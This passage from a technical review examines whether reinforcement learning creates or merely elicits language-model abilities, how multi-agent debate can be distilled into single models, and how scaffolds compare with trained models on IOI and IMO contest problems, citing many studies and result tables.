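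One study compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of tries grew. In the longest training run on competition problems, accuracy on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one try but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 tries.

The results of Chen and colleagues on MATH-500 show where the curves cross:

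| Tries per problem | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| 32 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 |

A crossover like this happens when training makes a model more reliable on some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 2% chance in the other half. Training raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average score with one try rises from 16% to 40%. With 256 tries, however, the original model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model can't solve more than half.

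The original model could have guessed some AIME answers in hundreds of tries, because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But when Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, they found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge clearly. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guesses will almost never pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the original model, although they checked only two problems. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. By contrast, a model that had learned from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger teacher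 can add abilities, while current reinforcement learning mostly finds existing ones more efficiently.

### Longer, broader and better-aimed training

One reply is that these models hadn't trained for long enough. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from the original model comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL lets training continue by periodically resetting the reference for this penalty to a recent copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses such resets when scores stop rising or suddenly drop.

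*BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had reached a plateau after 3,000 steps, but sampled 512 answers per problem instead of 16. The model's programming score rose by 1.48 points, twice as much as with continued training on 16 answers, which barely changed the mathematics score. More samples can evidently restart progress, but the gains were small, and a higher average score doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

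Chen and colleagues offer a stronger reply. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is already almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers and so hurt its performance on other problems. A fall in overall pass@256 could therefore hide some real gains.

During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the original model's on the difficult tests. The final method, which gives most weight to such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 stayed at 78.5%.

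These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can only narrow what a model can do, but "unsolvable" here means unsolved in 256 tries. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. For some of the newly solved problems, training may only have made rare successes more common.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains for several model families, both with one try per problem and with 256. Its method finds problems that a model can barely solve or cannot solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Since the teacher supplies new information, the result fits Yue and colleagues' view that a stronger teacher can add abilities.

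### Eliciting an ability and creating one

The dispute partly depends on what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the original model couldn't solve with any number of samples, given the same number of interactions with its tools. But a language model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write nearly any solution. By that standard, training on single-answer problems could hardly ever add a new ability.

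Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a more practical boundary, which is what a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within that boundary more reliable, and creates one if it moves the boundary. An answer that appears once in 10,000 tries is then outside the boundary with a budget of 256 samples but inside it with a budget of a million.

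Their analysis also explains why elicitation can look like a sudden new skill. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best solution changes the relative probability of two answers, a and b, by

ln(new ratio) = ln(old ratio) + [reward(a) − reward(b)] / β

If answer a was originally a thousand times rarer than b, it overtakes b once its advantage in reward exceeds 6.9β. A correct answer that ordinary testing would almost never have found can then become the model's usual one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked for such rare correct answers to 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved each within 64 tries.

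Improvements in single steps can have a similar effect. A model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right 60% of the time solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time, but at 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found this pattern in tasks that were practically impossible before training. It is then mostly a question of wording whether the result is a new skill or better use of old ones.

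When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model still seems to need to solve the task some of the time before training. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods failed on a path-finding task that the original model never solved, because no answer earned a reward. All four worked on a version that the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

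### What the loss of variety costs

In the MATH-500 results, 256 tries added 32 points to the original model's score and 16 to the trained model's. Much of that difference is unavoidable, because the trained model gets more answers right on its first try and so has less room to improve. But the trained model also scores lower than the original after 256 tries, which is a real loss. Its samples have become too similar, so when one attempt fails, the others tend to fail as well.

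More random sampling doesn't fully fix this. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to match the original model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems when both were given many tries.

The trained model is the better choice for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because they can't use a single success among 256 attempts. The original model may be better for someone who has automatic tests or a proof checker and enough compute for hundreds of attempts. Losing variety in its answers also slows the model's later training, which can reinforce a good answer only if the model still produces it sometimes.

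Developers can avoid some of the loss by stopping earlier. In Chen and colleagues' main training run, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the problems raised average accuracy on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try, but lowered it from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries. Their own method preserved variety better, but on OlympiadBench it scored 37.1% with one try, versus 39.6% for standard training.

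## Experiments that distil several roles into one model

Role splitting lets copies of a model read and criticise each other, whereas in voting each copy answers without seeing the others' work. Its records therefore contain objections and corrections as well as answers, and a student model can learn from all of these. Most experiments with role splitting use multi-agent debate, in which several copies answer the same question and then revise their answers after reading each other's.

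### A debate, round by round

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, give an example from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. One venue for a party costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food. Another costs $25 per guest with food included. How many guests make the costs equal? A debate among three copies might go like this:

1. Each copy answers alone. The first says 10. The other two forget the food at the first venue, divide 200 by 25 and say 8.
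2. The program shows each copy all three answers with their reasoning and asks for an updated answer. The second copy notices the missing food and changes to 10, but the third keeps 8.
3. The program does the same with the new answers, and the third copy changes to 10 as well.
4. The program takes a majority vote, which gives 10.

A vote after the first step would have given 8, so the discussion helped. The debate took nine calls, compared with one for the model without a scaffold. It would have failed if the first copy had switched to the majority's answer.

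### AgentArk

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train the benefits of debate into a single model. In their main experiments, five copies of Qwen3-32B debated mathematics and medical exam questions for up to three rounds. Another model compared the final answers with the answer key, and a judge picked out correct solutions that used different reasoning. Luo and colleagues prioritised records in which a copy began with a mistake and corrected it after reading a criticism.

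They then trained students with 0.6 to 8 billion weights in three ways:

1. The student imitates a successful debater's reasoning, followed by the answer.
2. The student imitates up to three different correct solutions to each question.
3. A second model learns to score single steps of reasoning by how well they agree with the debate's consensus. The student then practises by reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward.

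Training raised accuracy by 4.8% on average, a result Luo and colleagues describe as only slightly worse than the full debate. The average gain was 4% to 6% on familiar kinds of question and 1% to 3% on new ones. The third method was the most reliable. Using 10 or 20 debaters instead of five helped an 8-billion-parameter student slightly but did not help the smallest student.

Luo and colleagues also trained students on questions and correct answers alone, and concluded that this doesn't teach reasoning that carries over to other tasks. The table compares it with their third method, with each student training on the same kind of question as in the test:

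| Student | GSM8K: original | Answers only | Debates | Medical: original | Answers only | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

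Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse at mathematics. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that training on direct answers failed on school mathematics. On medical questions, training on answers worked about as well as training on debates for two students and clearly better for the other three. Medical questions depend mostly on facts, which a student can memorise without learning any reasoning.

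The average gain of 4.8% is also weak evidence that debate itself helps, because most of the students learned from a larger model. Qwen3-8B is a better test, since Luo and colleagues also trained it on debates among its own copies. After that training with the third method, it solved at most four more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than before, and its score on medical questions rose by less than 0.2 points. Both kinds of imitation lowered its GSM8K score. Most of the gain in the main experiments therefore probably came from the stronger teacher.

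Training changed how the students wrote. With the third method, their average score for checking intermediate steps, as rated by an automatic judge, rose from 2.41 to 4.07. But the three Qwen students in the table gained only about one point each on GSM8K, so evidently much of this visible checking didn't catch errors.

### What models keep from their own debates

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained four models on their own debates, without a stronger teacher or an answer key. Three copies debated 500 problems, and the majority's final answer served as the label. Subramaniam and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the responses that agreed with it. On new problems from the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

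| Model | Original bare | Original in debate | Trained bare | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 23% |

Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, so the shares are rough. On GSM8K, the shares range from −8% for GPT-3.5 to 194% for Llama 3. The median across the four models and three kinds of problem is about 46%. So a model can keep part of what it gains from debating with itself, at least after one round of training on a few hundred problems.

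### How much the discussion adds

A debate among five copies of a model over three rounds makes fifteen calls, and repeated sampling alone would already raise accuracy. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of discussion from that of sampling. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five copies' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among the five was right 71.5% of the time. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but the discussion lost about three of the points that sampling had gained.

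In 318 comparisons, multi-agent systems were tested against both a single answer and a method that uses several samples, such as voting. They beat the single answer in 123, but in 53 of those they did not beat the method that uses several samples. Across all 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points behind on average and failed to lead in 74%. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often such systems help in general.

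Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The debates scored 56.7%, while a vote among sixteen separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The copies scored 55.0% when they received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' real arguments. With 250 questions, none of these differences is reliable, but the results make a large benefit from the content of the arguments unlikely.

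In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue tests, require a model to combine several facts, for example by identifying a company's founder, then the founder's birthplace, then a river there.

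The five team designs divided the work differently. A sequential team had a planner, workers who solved one step each, and a model that combined their results. Another team solved subtasks in parallel. A third gave its members roles, such as fact extractor and sceptic. The last two were a debate between two models and an ensemble, in which a judge chose among separate answers. These are average accuracies over all four models and both tests, in percent:

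| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Single model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model outperformed the team designs at every token limit except 100, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, three of the team designs had almost caught up.

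Tran and Kiela explain the single model's lead with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Team members produce their messages from the context they started with, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. A single model that uses its full context perfectly can therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models don't use their context perfectly, so a team can sometimes do better. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on MuSiQue in a debate and 41.9% alone. But a prompt that asked the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of the debate's advantage may have come from making Gemini think longer.

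*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of teams. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to about twenty times the compute of a single chain of thought. The best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0%, and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model write answers, further copies combine these into new ones, and a last copy produces the final answer. Each score is the best of many configurations tried on the same questions, which favours designs with more settings to vary. Still, the mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting at similar compute is some evidence that combining answers can improve accuracy more than counting them does.

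Single reasoning models may also do well because their reasoning already includes something like a debate. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes chains of thought in which different perspectives question and answer one another. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy led models to write more of this conversation. Their reasoning also improved faster when they were first fine-tuned on dialogues rather than monologues. If so, such models have learned to split roles within their own text, and an outside debate would partly repeat this.

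### How discussion can lower accuracy

Wynn and colleagues compared votes before and after two rounds of debate, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten, though often within the margin of error. The largest drop was on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six of the ten. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models improved from 88.4% to 92.8%, perhaps because a correct calculation is easy to recognise once it is written down.

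The main cause was that models gave up correct answers to agree with the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this with two probabilities. In each round, a wrong copy becomes right with probability *a*, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of answers is right before the round, the fraction afterwards is

p + (1 − p)·a − p·b

Suppose one round of debate corrects a fraction *a* of a group's wrong answers and makes a fraction *b* of its right answers wrong. Accuracy rises if it starts below *a* / (*a* + *b*) and falls if it starts above. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the turning point is 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66% in one round, but a group that starts at 90% drops to 84%. Better models therefore also need to be better at resisting bad arguments, or debate will lower their accuracy. An outside check, such as a program that runs tests,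 can reject changes from right to wrong, which brings *b* close to zero and moves the turning point towards 100%.

The formula treats *a* and *b* as constant, although a copy is presumably more likely to change its answer when all the others disagree with it. It also doesn't describe the final vote, which becomes less reliable when the copies are too similar. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, all five copies gave the same wrong answer to 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A student could learn these errors, as with training on votes.

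### Roles that are harder to merge

The data processing inequality assumes that one model can see everything the team sees. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested what happens when no model can, by dividing the evidence among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had to choose between four options. The shared facts favoured a wrong option, while the private facts favoured the right one. The copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 1.0% for a vote among thirty separate answers that used almost the same number of tokens. Communication clearly improved accuracy, but guessing would have scored 25%. All five copies mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. A single copy given all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

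Merging the roles therefore works far better when the evidence fits into one context. Separate contexts are more useful when there is too much material for one model to read well, or when much of it is misleading. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the sequential team of Qwen3-30B models did better than the single model. The single model still did better when they replaced 30%.

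Parallel work is also hard to merge into one model, because ten helpers can read ten long reports at the same time, while a single chain of thought has to read them one after another. Training can teach the single model to do all of the work, but not to do it as quickly. The need for different tools is a weaker reason to keep roles separate, since one model can often use all of them unless security rules forbid it.

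Specialised models can also keep a team's answers varied. Subramaniam and colleagues gave each member of their debating team its own weights. They trained some members on their own successful first answers, and others as critics on debates in which they had kept or switched to the majority's answer. After one round of training, this team of Phi-3 models scored 58.8% on MATH, compared with 56.8% for a team of identical trained copies, a difference within the margin of error. After five rounds the specialised team reached 66.0%, whereas training a single model helped only in the first round and later lowered its score.

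This resembles the loss of variety in reinforcement learning. A team with several sets of weights can avoid some of that loss, but it costs much more to train and run. The experiment doesn't rule out that a single model could match the team, because Subramaniam and colleagues did not distil the final, improved team back into one model. They suggest doing so to reduce the cost of running the team.

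### Models that direct their own helpers

A developer can also keep the team and train a model to manage it, which is absorption in the third sense. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls such a system an agent swarm. One model, the orchestrator, plans the task and can create a helper at any point. It chooses each helper's role, model, tools and context, runs several helpers at once, and combines their reports. In an ordinary multi-agent scaffold, a programmer makes most of these choices before the task begins.

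It makes sense to let the model decide whether to split up the work, because a fixed scaffold would suit only some models. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs and proving them correct. Dividing the work into subgoals for several agents helped Gemini 3 considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better with agents that worked through the problem in sequence.

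Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is the best-documented commercial model with this kind of training. During reinforcement learning, the model could choose to create a helper just as it could choose to call a tool. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the version with Kimi K2.6, released in April, which can run up to 300 helpers at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in a task, without roles or workflows written by hand.

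Moonshot AI says the swarm works 4.5 times as fast as a single agent working in sequence. That is far less than 300 times, but some steps always have to wait for others. If 22% of a task must happen in order, even unlimited helpers can't finish it more than about 4.5 times as fast. A faster swarm also isn't necessarily more accurate.

Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* whose developer explicitly says it trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code also lets a model start sub-agents, but its documentation doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the model to direct them. The survey treats K2.6's larger numbers as evidence of what the product can run, not of what training achieved. To measure how much Kimi learned from this training, researchers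 would have to compare the model before and after it, with the same sub-agents available both times.

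## Contest programming and mathematics: pipelines and the models that followed

International school contests give a long record of scaffolds and the models that came after them, because new problems appear every year and the scoring rules stay much the same. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs for six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks, many of which are easier versions of the full problem. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and only the best result on each subtask counts, so the rules already allow a kind of best-of-50 with a perfect checker.

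### The pipeline around o1-ioi

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 that had practised longer on hard programming problems by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the scaffold that engineers built around it:

1. The scaffold splits each problem into subtasks, and the model writes 10,000 programs for each one.
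2. The model also writes programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The scaffold collects 256 inputs, each approved by at least 75% of the checking programs.
3. It runs every candidate on these inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by their members' average score. A learned scoring function rates each candidate, and candidates lose points for errors on the generated inputs or for failing the problem's public tests. A cluster also drops in the ranking each time the scaffold submits a program from it.
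5. It submits up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask, and leaves a subtask once a program has earned full marks on it.

The engineers set the penalty sizes by simulating earlier contests. The general design came from DeepMind's AlphaCode systems. The second system wrote up to a million programs per problem and beat 85% of contestants on Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

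OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests to measure what each part of its own system added:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without trained reasoning | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full scaffold | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The scaffold added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, 285 of them from the simple filter. The model could run its own code while reasoning, so it could have made this check itself, but it evidently still submitted many programs that failed.

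In the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points with its scaffold, near the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 random candidates per problem would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the scaffold's selection recovered only 57 of the 206-point gap between 50 random submissions and 10,000.

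### o3 without the pipeline

OpenAI's next model, o3, was rated 510 points above o1-ioi running with its full scaffold, which implies an expected score of 95% against it. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the IOI 2024 problems, which were newer than its training data, with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI did not split the problems into subtasks or cluster the candidate solutions for this run.

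The model did some of the scaffold's work in its own reasoning. When a fast solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. In one published example, the inputs were random strings of up to four letters. The scaffold had also compared outputs on generated inputs, but it compared thousands of candidates with one another. OpenAI reports that o3 learned to write these checks during reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it to. This is absorption in the second and third senses, since the model carries out the checks in its chain of thought and needs a tool to run the code.

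Even so, o3 had some outside help. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 produced with the most reasoning, and the contest's grader then found the best result on each subtask. The published comparison has no score for a single attempt or for 50 random ones, so it is unknown how much this selection rule helped. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, found that a similar rule did worse than random selection with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The longest attempts scored 277 points on the IOI 2025 problems, while random ones scored 300.

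### Pipelines for open models

Samadi and colleagues later built GenCluster, a scaffold much like the pipeline that o3 had made unnecessary. In GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b writes 5,000 programs per subtask, which are clustered by their outputs on 100 test inputs. The program with the longest reasoning in each cluster then represents it in a tournament, where the model compares two programs at a time. Clusters with more wins get priority for the 50 submissions.

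This raised the score from 300 to 446.75, above the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3. Most of the gain came from the tournament, since ranking clusters by size gave 299.87 and ranking them by majority vote 314.22. Using reasoning length to choose each cluster's entrant also helped, although it had failed as a rule for the whole pool. When entrants were chosen at random, the score fell to 406.49.

So a reasoning model could still gain almost 150 points from better selection. It also needed many samples to choose from. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored only 332.

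Later systems reached gold with smaller models and fewer samples by using the grader's verdicts as feedback. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. In each round, the model wrote 40 programs using the verdicts on earlier submissions. It scored 439.28 within 2,000 generations and could reach 507.66 within 5,000.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured both training and a scaffold on IOI 2025. They fine-tuned two NVIDIA models on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and also trained the smaller one with reinforcement learning. Their scaffold, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another, then adds the official subtask scores to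 the prompt for the next round.

| Model | Original, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Trained, after one round | Trained, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 130 | 291 | 361 | 468 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 273 | 304 | 344 | 502 |

The larger model's increase from 304 to 502 does not isolate the effect of self-correction, because the two scores come from different conditions. The 304 is the average for one program per problem, with no feedback. The 502 was reached with up to 1,000 programs per problem, 50 submissions and the official scores. Repeated sampling without any correction can reach a similar score if the grader scores every attempt. The trained model's best results from 200 independent attempts came to 505 points. The advantage of GenCorrect is that it reached that level within the contest's limit of 50 submissions.

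The smaller model also shows how training can replace one scaffold and make the next one more valuable. Before training, it scored 272 points with the best of 200 graded attempts. After training, it scored 291 with a single attempt, so the absorbed share is 113%. But the best of 200 attempts by the trained model scored 461, so repeated sampling now added 170 points, compared with 142 before training. The absorbed share also includes what the model learned from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores about 332 with one attempt. The training data included examples of the teacher improving an earlier solution, which prepared the students to work inside GenCorrect.

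For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues accepted a weaker bare model in order to get more out of the scaffold. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let the model write 3.7 times as much text in the same time. They ran the system during the contest under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, though outside the official ranking and with up to 760 graphics cards. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human. They had also added a selection step based on GenCluster to the last round. Five later runs without these adaptations averaged 522, with a range of 495 to 546, so the adaptations made no clear difference.

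### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also has six problems, worth seven points each, but contestants write proofs and people grade them, so there is no automatic verdict to feed back during the contest. In 2024, DeepMind's systems came within one point of gold with the help of formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access and used only general-purpose techniques. Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, and its instructions included hints about olympiad problems. So at least one of the two had some search built in, and OpenAI's model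 could also have sampled in parallel, since that doesn't require tools.

At about the same time, outside researchers reached gold level with publicly available models. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang used a loop that writes a proof, looks for errors and revises it, and it worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without such a loop as decent, taking the best of four attempts. It argues that Deep Think's medal mostly realised potential already visible in earlier models. If so, the external loop and the specially prepared model elicited much the same ability.

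### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2026

By July 2026 the leading models had almost reached the maximum score at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect 42 for a model from the Chinese company RedNote. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five other models on the same problems, first in their makers' own coding agents and then in AutoFyn, a more elaborate scaffold. AutoFyn splits the work among planners, builders and reviewers, searches for counterexamples to claims in the proofs, and starts each round with a fresh context and saved notes.

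| Model | Maker's own agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32 |

The two strongest models needed little or no help, while the other three gained between 6 and 11 points with AutoFyn but still never solved the third problem. Hasan and colleagues stress that the two set-ups also differ in running time, tools and access to reference material, so the gains can't be credited to the loop alone.

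Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, found a similar pattern in programming. Their scaffold, HOA, has one agent write a solution and an independent agent review it, over repeated rounds. On the IOI 2026 problems, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 562 points to 600, Kimi K3 from 400 to 600 and GLM-5.3 from 249 to 428. Weaker models don't always benefit more, since DeepSeek V4 Pro started below Kimi K3, at 347 points, and gained only 64.

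When a model already scores near the maximum, a small gain from a scaffold doesn't mean that the model has absorbed it. On the IMO, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems both with and without HOA, even though each proof had to pass a computer check. On 100 problems from Lean-Eval, a test of research-level mathematics, the same model solved 34 in its ordinary agent and stopped making progress after about 30 hours. With HOA it continued to improve and reached 63 after 150 hours. Part of that gain may come from HOA's library of previously proved lemmas, but the scaffold still helped a model that no longer needed it for the olympiad.

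### Training and search in one olympiad system

NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 olympiad is the best-documented case of combining training with search. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialist versions of Nemotron-3-Ultra. They fine-tuned one on about 415,000 records of DeepSeek-V4-Pro working in a scaffold that wrote proofs, then criticised and revised them for up to three rounds. More than half of these records were judgements of proofs. They used reinforcement learning to train the other version to write proofs.

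They tested each version on 30 problems, worth 210 points in total, with up to eight rounds of search. In the first round, the model wrote 128 proofs per problem and checked them itself. In later rounds, it revised the most promising proofs.

| Model | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 8 | Including the best unaccepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 72 | 145 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned on the scaffold's records | 70 | 98 | 147 | 165 |
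| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 82 | 152 | 180 |

Fine-tuning doubled the first-round score, about the same gain as the original model got from one extra round of search. After eight rounds, however, the two models scored almost the same, so on these problems fine-tuning on the scaffold's records mostly helped the model find proofs sooner. Reinforcement learning left a clearer advantage at the end. None of these scores measures the model without a scaffold, because the first round already includes many attempts and checks. A version that judges its own proofs more strictly will also get fewer accepted.

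Combining the versions worked better than running any one of them for longer. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the first-round attempts of the reinforcement-learning version, its best proofs rose from 135 points to 139. Using the same extra computation for attempts by the fine-tuned version brought the total to 159. Giving copies of one model different instructions may not provide the same variety. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) assigned different reasoning strategies to copies of a model that voted on 50 olympiad-level problems, and none of the variations helped. The weaker strategies reduced accuracy more than they reduced shared errors.

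With all three versions, the system scored 30 points in the official contest, one above the gold threshold. It lost twelve points on two problems where its own checkers had scored the proofs too highly. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later made the same mistake. More rounds of search can't reliably correct an error that all the available checkers miss.

### Replacement and its causes

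A new model replaces a scaffold if it does better without the scaffold than the old model did with it. By that standard, o3 replaced o1-ioi's pipeline on Codeforces, and Claude Fable 5 in an ordinary agent did better than Claude Opus 4.8 in AutoFyn. Meeting this standard doesn't show that the new model learned from the scaffold. The formula for the absorbed share gives 225% for the Codeforces ratings, but this figure means little, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer data. OpenAI doesn't report training o3 on the programs that o1-ioi's pipeline selected, and attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning alone.

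Even on that account, the model may have absorbed some of what the pipeline did. The most valuable part of the pipeline was a filter that discarded code that failed tests, and reinforcement learning on programming problems rewards code that passes them. Training against this kind of check could have taught the model to write code that needed less checking afterwards. But general progress would explain the published scores equally well.

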